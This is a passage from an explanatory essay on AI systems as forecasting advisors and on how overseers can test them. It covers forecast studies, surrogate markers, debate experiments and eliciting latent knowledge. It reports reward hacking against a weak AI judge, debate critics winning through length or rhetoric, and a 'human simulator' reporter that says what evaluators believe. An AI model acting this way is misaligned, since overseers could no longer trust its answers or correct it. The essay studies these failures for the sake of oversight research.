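where SE is the trial's standard error. Vivalt therefore subtracts SE² wherever it is known. On those questions, Astra's mean squared error falls from 0.024 to 0.015, and is 55 per cent lower than the error from predicting the average effect in other papers.

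The study has no human forecasters for comparison, but it does compare its results with past research. In an older collection of development programmes, predicting each study from a meta-analysis of the others gave a median error of 0.093. This shows that one trial often predicts the next poorly, but it doesn't prove that a model beats a meta-analysis, because the programmes and outcomes were different.

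### Forecasting changes to a computer program

Researchers can also exclude leakage by creating the results themselves. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine learning programs, on eight tasks such as identifying dog breeds. They requested improvements in half the cases and changes that would make the program worse in the other half. Five models then forecast the new score from the program, its original score and the proposed change. The table covers the 269 changes with usable results. R² is the squared correlation between forecasts and results.

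| Model | Right direction | R² | Forecast change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The models differed much more in R² than in how often they got the direction right. Accuracy also depended on the task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for recognizing toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds.

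Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that every model underestimates large changes. When a change improved the score by two units, Opus 5.5 had forecast an improvement of about 1.2 on average. But even an unbiased forecaster will show this pattern if it is sometimes unsure, because nobody can know in advance which ideas will do unusually well. An overseer who has a forecast and wants to know what result to expect needs the slope in the last column, which equals R² divided by the slope in the fourth. This slope is below one for every model. For example, when Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of one unit, the actual gain averaged about 0.8.

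By the measure that matters to an overseer, these models also exaggerated. The corresponding slopes in Vivalt's study were 0.86 to 0.90 for the three newest models. An overseer with a record of past forecasts can correct for this by shrinking new forecasts, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones.

### Drug trials and laboratory experiments

Leakage is harder to exclude in medicine, where results can appear in a press release or at a conference years before a journal publishes them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, built a system that searches the web for the earliest mention of each trial's results. They then checked 50 trials by hand, spending two to four hours on each, and the only possible leak they found was a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

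The Summer 2025 test has 857 questions about 240 drug trials with no public results before the end of August 2025. When asked whether a drug would do significantly better than the comparison treatment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74 per cent, where guessing would score 50. A small neural network, trained on facts such as the size and phase of 7,292 earlier trials, scored 68. But the small network did better at predicting whether a trial would meet a stated goal, scoring 68 to the language models' 58. Both language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

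CT Open also includes an older test, and Opus 4.5 could have seen some of the answers in training. It scored 80 per cent on that test's questions about stated goals, 22 points more than on the newer test. The newer questions were probably harder, since GPT-5's score also fell by 19 points between the two tests, so the gap is weak evidence of leakage.

Models have done worst on laboratory science. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. With web search turned off, the models answered between 14 and 26 per cent correctly, and human experts about 20 per cent. The experts' accuracy rose with how predictable they considered a result, from about 5 per cent for results they thought impossible to predict without an experiment to about 80 per cent for those they thought most predictable.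 The models' accuracy was about 20 per cent at every level of confidence.

Vivalt's models were much better calibrated. For five of the six, the intervals meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time did so between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. Most of these models are newer than those in *SciPredict*, and effects in economics trials fall within a fairly narrow range, which makes it easier to judge how wide an interval should be. In the laboratory sciences, an overseer could ask a human expert which forecasts to trust, since models there also did better on questions that experts had rated as predictable.

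### What text can teach about actions

Text isn't purely observational data, so the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out good forecasts of experiments by a system that only learns to predict text. A medical journal reports what happened when researchers assigned a drug at random, and a repair manual describes what happens when someone closes a valve. A model that learns to predict such sentences learns the results of interventions second-hand.

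A language model also learns the mistakes in its training text. For example, many medical articles from before 2002 said that hormone therapy protects the heart, and a model trained on them would have learned that mistake.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models only repeat causal knowledge. They propose that the models' training text comes from a "meta" causal model, whose variables are facts about what causes what. A language model that learns correlations between statements of these facts can output "smoking causes cancer" without having any model of smoking or cancer. Their tests suggested that the models of 2023 didn't even repeat causal knowledge well.

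Recall can't fully explain correct forecasts of results that nobody had published. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's R² also rose from 0.28 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.38 at its highest, which would be surprising if the model were only recalling something it had read. The model could still be working from similar experiments without understanding why they turned out as they did. That approach can fail when a small difference between two experiments matters. In CT Open, a small model forecasting a trial called MIRACLE found a comparable trial called MARVEL, but didn't account for MIRACLE enrolling the patients MARVEL had excluded.

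A model can also learn from text how to find out what an action does. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) shows that a system trained only on recorded data can learn to experiment first and then pursue its goal, if it can intervene once deployed. An advisor trained this way might not know which of two drugs works, but it could tell the hospital which trial to run.

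### Tests of causal reasoning

Some researchers test reasoning separately from knowledge. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a set of more than 200,000 problems in which a model is told which variables are correlated and must decide whether a causal conclusion follows. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, both must be causes of C, assuming there are no hidden causes and no correlations that happen to cancel out.

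*DeepImagine* (2026) summarizes two other lines of work, in which strong models gave plausible but brittle causal arguments and had difficulty with formal causal reasoning. Those results come from older models. Newer ones may have overcome the difficulty with formal problems, but even perfect reasoning can't supply a fact missing from the premises.

Tests based on real policies raise a more lasting worry. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on published findings in economics and social science, and found that they systematically failed when the finding was counter-intuitive. A government most needs advice in those cases, because it can already guess the others. If 90 of 100 trials turn out as most people would expect, an advisor that always gives the expected answer is right 90 per cent of the time but tells the government nothing new.

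Models may also have trouble predicting interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. According to *The AI interviewer*, a study that used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 154 psychology experiments reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. The hospital that wanted to combine two treatments with a second drug needed to know about an interaction.

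### From a track record to an untried policy

A model's good forecasting record is evidence about a new forecast only to the extent that the new question resembles the old ones. The experiments people run are an unusual sample of possible actions, because somebody thought each one was ethical, affordable and worth trying. No central bank, for example, has registered a plan to assign monetary policy rules at random. Vivalt's study narrowed the sample further by including only trials with a detailed public plan and results that matched it. Models tended to forecast trials with longer descriptions more accurately.

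Two advisors can predict the results of every trial of a programme equally well and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Suppose a city has 100,000 people looking for work, and a trial randomly gives job training to 1,000 of them and nothing to another 1,000. Advisor A believes that training creates new jobs. Advisor B believes that the number of jobs is fixed, so each trained person who finds work takes a job that somebody else would have had.

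Both advisors expect training to raise employment among the trained by 10 percentage points, or 100 people. According to B, those 100 jobs would otherwise have gone to the other 99,000 jobseekers, so employment in the comparison group falls by only 0.1 points. A therefore forecasts a difference of 10 points between the groups, and B forecasts 10.1. If about half the participants find work, the trial's standard error is about 2.2 points, which is too large to distinguish the two forecasts. But if the city trains everyone, A predicts employment will rise by 10 points and B predicts it won't change.

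More trials of the same kind would add to both advisors' track records without helping the city choose between them. A useful experiment would train different shares of jobseekers in different towns, with both advisors forecasting the results beforehand.

Similar problems arise when an AI system measures the outcome of an experiment instead of forecasting it. *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences* (Cadei, Demirel and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that record ants' behaviour from videos. The estimated effect is right if the system's errors average zero within each treatment group, and high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the treated and untreated groups are the same size, a behaviour occurs in half the videos in each, and the system misses a tenth of the cases among treated ants only. It labels 97.5 per cent of all videos correctly, but its labels imply that the treatment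 reduces the behaviour by five percentage points. A system that is right in one experiment can also be wrong in the next. If two treatments leave the same visible residue but have different effects, a system trained on the first may predict the first treatment's effect when applied to the second.

### Testing the advisor on its own advice

A better test for a particular use is to score forecasts of the effects of the actions the advisor will recommend. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, looked for such tests in 113 works, most on systems that model how another agent thinks or behaves. In the main evaluations, they found only two tests in which researchers assigned an action, recorded a real person's response and compared it with an explicit forecast. One concerned an educational game and the other people's trust in a robot. None of the 25 works on language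 models contained such a test in any of its experiments. The sample isn't exhaustive, and they don't claim it represents the whole field.

They propose an experiment on negotiation. Confounding makes recorded conversations a poor test, because people may make concessions when they already expect a deal. In the experiment, the system would reach a chosen point in a conversation and forecast the chance of acceptance after each of two messages, one conceding an item and one defending the existing offer. A coin toss would decide which message to send. The researchers would score the forecast by its squared error, a proper scoring rule, and compare it with two simpler forecasts:

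- One uses only the conversation so far. If the full model beats it, knowing which message comes next improves the forecast.
- The other uses only the average acceptance rate for each message. If the full model beats that too, the conversation also helps.

Even an advisor that passes may not choose well. In the study of the educational game, a change that improved the forecasts led to a policy with worse results. Forecasts can improve mostly where the choice is already obvious and stay poor for the few close decisions.

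### When advisors agree

An overseer might ask several advisors about the untried policy and trust an answer they all give. How much this helps depends on how often they are wrong about the same things. Suppose two advisors each answer yes-or-no questions with an error rate of 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is

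0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 6 per cent

Now suppose that whenever one is wrong, the other is also wrong three times out of four. Both are then wrong 15 per cent of the time and both right 75 per cent, and the chance of error when they agree is

0.15 / (0.75 + 0.15) ≈ 17 per cent

The second advisor has barely reduced the original 20 per cent. The advisors also now agree 90 per cent of the time, up from 68, so an overseer who took frequent agreement as a sign of reliability would become more confident with less reason to be.

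Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of different language models overlap. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance. They found that the mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. This might be because developers train their models on much the same text, but the finding doesn't establish the cause.

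A third AI system may not be a neutral judge between two advisors. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher scores to models similar to themselves. This bias may be weaker when models forecast measurable results, since Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas.

Vivalt suggests running experiments where the forecasts are most uncertain and the answer could change a decision. This is sensible, but it would miss confident mistakes that the models share. To find those, an overseer needs a second advisor trained on different data. The small neural network in CT Open, for example, was not trained on medical articles. It is no more accurate overall than the language models, but it is less likely to repeat a mistake from the medical literature. Its agreement with a language model is therefore stronger evidence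 that a forecast is right than agreement from a second language model with the same score.

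## Two advisors who disagree only about the distant future

Forecasts of experiments are easy to score when the results arrive within a year or two. In an online discussion of AI oversight, one participant raised a harder case, in which two AI systems agree about everything people can check in the next few months but disagree about what an action would cause in five years. Another replied that the overseer could still test the two systems, because forecasts that start out the same and end up different must first differ at some date, and the overseer can check them against what happens then.

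Suppose a country is thinking of releasing a foreign beetle that eats a crop pest. Both advisors expect the number of pests to halve every year, starting from 100 per field. Advisor A expects no other effects. Advisor B expects the beetles to start eating native bees once there are fewer than 10 pests per field.

### Searching for the first difference

Let Hₜ be everything that anyone could record in the first t months after the release. The advisors agree up to month t if

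P_A(Hₜ | do(release)) = P_B(Hₜ | do(release))

Because Hₜ includes all the earlier records, advisors who agree up to month 30 also agree up to month 20, and once they differ, they differ for every longer period. The overseer can therefore find the first difference by repeatedly halving the interval. Over ten years, the advisors differ by month 60, agree up to month 30 and differ by month 45. At most seven such questions are enough to find the right month out of 120. Here it is month 40, when the number of pests first falls below 10. (Comparing forecasts for single months might miss the earliest difference, because two forecasts can diverge, meet again and diverge a second time.)

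The search assumes that the advisors disagree about what will happen. Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, points out that people with the same model of the world can still reach different conclusions because they give different weight to the long term. No experiment can settle that kind of dispute. Suppose both advisors expect the beetles to bring in $10 million a year for ten years and cause a single loss of $150 million in the tenth. If each year counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, the gains are worth $76 million and the loss $90 million, so the country shouldn't release the beetles. At 10 per cent, the gains are worth $59 million and the loss $52 million, so the country should release them.

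When the models themselves differ, Takahashi recommends looking for an observation or intervention for which their predictions are far enough apart to distinguish the models. The search shows when such an observation would become possible, but the overseer may not be able to use it.

One obstacle is that both forecasts are about a release that hasn't happened. Unless the country releases the beetles, nobody will see what happens in month 40. But by month 40 of a release, the beetles will have spread everywhere and nobody will be able to remove them, so the overseer would find out which advisor was right by suffering the harm the test was supposed to prevent.

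Advisor B also predicts an abrupt change. B expects no loss of bees for 39 months, so there is no small early loss to look for. Even a gradual loss may be hard to detect early. Suppose B instead predicted that the release would reduce the number of bees by 1 per cent in the first year, 2 per cent in the second, 4 per cent in the third and so on, and that the yearly count normally varies by about 10 per cent because of the weather. The advisors' forecasts would differ from the first year, but the loss wouldn't reach twice the normal variation until the sixth.

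The first difference may also be something nobody can measure. B might believe that the beetles' appetite for bees starts to develop in month 20 through changes in their brains. If no instrument can detect those changes, Hₜ doesn't include them, and the search still returns month 40.

The overseer can often do better by asking B why the change happens in month 40. B answers that pests will be scarce by then, and a biologist can make pests scarce today. Putting beetles in a closed greenhouse with bees and very few pests is a separating intervention, since A and B predict different results. The test might take only a few weeks. But this works only if people can reproduce the cause on a small scale. If B expected the beetles to evolve a preference for bees over many generations, in a population of billions, the overseer would learn very little from a greenhouse test.

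### Heart drugs that improved an early marker

People who can't wait for the outcome they care about often measure something that changes sooner, which medical researchers call a surrogate. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors hoped the drugs would also prevent deaths.

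The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers had tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, using a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats stopped. They then randomly assigned the 1,727 patients whose beats a drug had suppressed to take either that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, the results for two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, were:

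| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7–8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6–4.5) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients who took them, and the researchers stopped giving both.

Suppose that before the trial one advisor had predicted fewer extra beats and fewer deaths, and another had predicted fewer extra beats and more deaths. The heart monitors would have confirmed that both were right about the beats. The advisors' forecasts would first have differed on the number of deaths in the first month. But if patients died at a steady rate, there would have been about six deaths on the drugs and two on placebo that month, a difference that could easily be chance. Milder events gave no sign of the danger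 either, since fainting and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were no more common on the drugs than on placebo in the trial's later results.

Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, use these drugs as an example of the surrogate paradox. The paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. They list three ways this can happen:

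- The treatment also harms patients by a route that doesn't involve the surrogate.
- A confounder affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, damaged heart muscle might cause both extra beats and sudden death, so the beats would look dangerous even if suppressing them did no good.
- The treatment improves the surrogate in some patients, but the surrogate matters more for others.

The third can happen even without a confounder or a separate harmful effect. Suppose every untreated patient has 20 extra beats an hour. A drug reduces this to zero in 90 per cent of patients and raises it to 100 in the rest, so the average falls from 20 to 10. If the risk of death is 2 per cent with no extra beats, 3 per cent with 20 and 40 per cent with 100, the drug raises the death rate from 3 to 5.8 per cent. Most patients benefit slightly, but the few whose extra beats increase are much more likely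 to die.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele turned the three mechanisms into questions that researchers can ask before trusting a surrogate. As *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* notes, the answers are a subjective assessment. Researchers with many earlier trials can also estimate the risk statistically. Suppose the effects on the surrogate and on the outcome have averages β_S and β_T across those trials, follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations of 1, and have a correlation of ρ. If a new treatment improves the surrogate by s, and we ignore sampling error, the probability that it harms the outcome is

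Φ(−[β_T + ρ(s − β_S)] / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both averages are 1 and ρ is 0.8, a treatment with an average effect on the surrogate has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, and one with twice that effect has a 0.1 per cent chance. If ρ is only 0.5, the chances are 12 and 4 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the new treatment comes from the same population as the old ones. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) relaxes that assumption. It lets the relationship between surrogate and outcome shift in the new study and estimates how likely the paradox then becomes, but the researcher still has to decide how large a shift to allow. Some patients can also be harmed even when the average risk is low. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work that bounds the share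 of patients whose surrogate improves while their outcome worsens.

If no country has tried a policy, there are no earlier trials from which to estimate the correlation. Healthy bees two years after the release would be a poor surrogate for healthy bees after five, because B predicts healthy bees at two years and losses later.

### Letting the advisors argue

The overseer could also ask each advisor to find the weaknesses in the other's case. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. In it, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge (a person or a weaker AI) picks the winner. Developers could train the systems to win. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

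*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers chose the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In consultancy, where a single AI argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within what chance could produce.

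The result is encouraging, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 that guessing would give. The judges in the debate group also started below 50, so a debate that only left them unsure would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing.

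AI judges had mixed results. Without being told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that fall could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when debate helps an AI judge. In its experiments, one model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

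Earlier experiments with people also had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate and 60.0 per cent after consultancy. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people given a single argument for each side answered 73 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 69 per cent for people who only chatted with the AI and 75 per cent for the AI alone. In a second experiment, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

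A skilled debater may also win for the wrong reasons. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, fallacies, length or an early framing of the case. Among 369 human judges, this moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (2.9 to 14.2), whichever suspect that side accused. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have less effect, though an AI trained to win debates would also keep whatever rhetoric worked.

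Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in training and describe it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for training on the true answers. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, though it left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.

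### Disputes in which neither side can point to a test

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, which they needed to score the judges. The debaters could usually point to something that would help the judge find it, such as an input that makes a program fail or a detail in the story. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in reading-comprehension experiments weakened when the judge could also see the text, which suggests some of the benefit came from debaters finding the relevant passage.

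The advisors in the beetle dispute can't do this if their models agree about all the evidence that the judge can check. As with the matching coins, such evidence leaves the odds between the models unchanged, however long the debate lasts. If a judge has already taken all the evidence into account and then becomes much more confident in A, A's rhetoric may be the reason.

Real judges don't know all the evidence or everything it implies, so a debate can still be useful. B might find an old report of the beetles eating bees during a drought in their native country. If A's model made that report very unlikely, the two models were not equivalent after all. A debate might also reveal a contradiction in one model, or lead the advisors to the greenhouse experiment. But if the advisors still disagree after finding every test anyone can run, the judge can only decide whose initial assumptions were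 more plausible. The judge should report that as a probability, and an overseer shouldn't treat it as a finding about beetles. Zero-sum scoring of the forecasts doesn't help either, because nobody can score them until the bees have died or survived.

### Honest answers and expected answers

Perhaps advisor A already knows that the beetles will eat the bees and isn't saying so. If so, an honest answer from A would end the dispute without an experiment. Getting such answers is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano and colleagues illustrated with the example of a diamond in a vault. They use "direct translator" for a reporter that answers honestly and "human simulator" for one that says what people would believe.

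Correct training labels can't separate the human simulator from the direct translator, and predictable mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people mislabel 2 per cent of the training examples in a way that a machine can predict, the simulator can match every label, while a direct translator with perfect information matches only 98 per cent. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn, every AI that chooses optimally under all conditions will give the answers the evaluator believes rather than the ones it believes itself.

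Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to collect better training examples. In one, a person secretly tampers with the camera and then labels the video, since that person knows what happened even if observers don't. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But the reporter could instead imitate a very careful observer, who would check for every trick a person could think of and still miss tricks that only the AI could invent.

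Another idea is to use AI assistants, perhaps trained by debate, to teach people more about how the vault works. Christiano and colleagues argue that this could fail even if the assistants were perfectly honest. Training might build useful facts into a network far more efficiently than any research process could explain them to people, so the network might always use tricks that people don't know. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, so their argument doesn't show that this one would usually fail.

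*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. The predictor must express its reasoning about hidden facts as statements in ordinary language, and training penalizes it for assigning inconsistent probabilities to them. The design also distinguishes a statement of fact from a report of what a person would say, which is the difference between the two reporters. The design can reveal only the knowledge that the predictor can put into words.

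Even a complete solution would tell the overseer only what each advisor believes. If A believes the bees are safe and B believes they aren't, two honest reporters will repeat the disagreement. Honesty would still help, because the overseer could ask each advisor how confident it is and which assumption matters most.

### Choosing before the dispute is settled

A trial that the country can undo is attractive, but it may not test what the advisors disagree about. Sterile beetles, for example, would die out within a season, but they wouldn't make pests scarce, so both advisors would expect the bees to be fine. Releasing fertile beetles on a remote island could distinguish between the advisors' predictions while limiting the damage, but it would take 40 months, and the beetles might escape. The greenhouse trial is quicker and safer, though beetles may behave differently indoors.

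Another option is a choice that works under both models. Suppose rotating crops would control the pest less well than the beetles would, but wouldn't affect the bees. The table gives each choice's total value to the country in millions of dollars. The greenhouse test costs $2 million in delay, and we assume for now that its result is always correct.

| Choice | If A is right | If B is right |
|---|---|---|
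| Release the beetles now | +10 | −50 |
| Rotate crops | +6 | +6 |
| Test in a greenhouse, then choose | +8 | +4 |

If p is the probability that B is right, releasing the beetles now is worth 10 − 60p on average, and testing first is worth 8 − 4p. Testing is the best choice if p is between about 4 and 50 per cent. Below that range the country should release the beetles now, and above it the country should rotate crops without testing. The advisors don't have to agree on p if the overseer is confident that it lies within the range.

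The answer changes if the test is unreliable. Suppose that when B is right, the greenhouse test has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly showing that the beetles are safe. Testing is then worth −1.6 on average if B is right, and it is better than rotating crops only if p is below 21 per cent. These figures depend on the test's error rate, which A and B may also disagree about.

Rotating crops protects the bees, but it gives up $4 million if A is right and teaches the country nothing new about the beetles. Some decisions have no option that is good under both models. For example, if the pest would destroy the country's orchards within two years and crop rotation couldn't save them, waiting for an island trial would be as irreversible as releasing the beetles.
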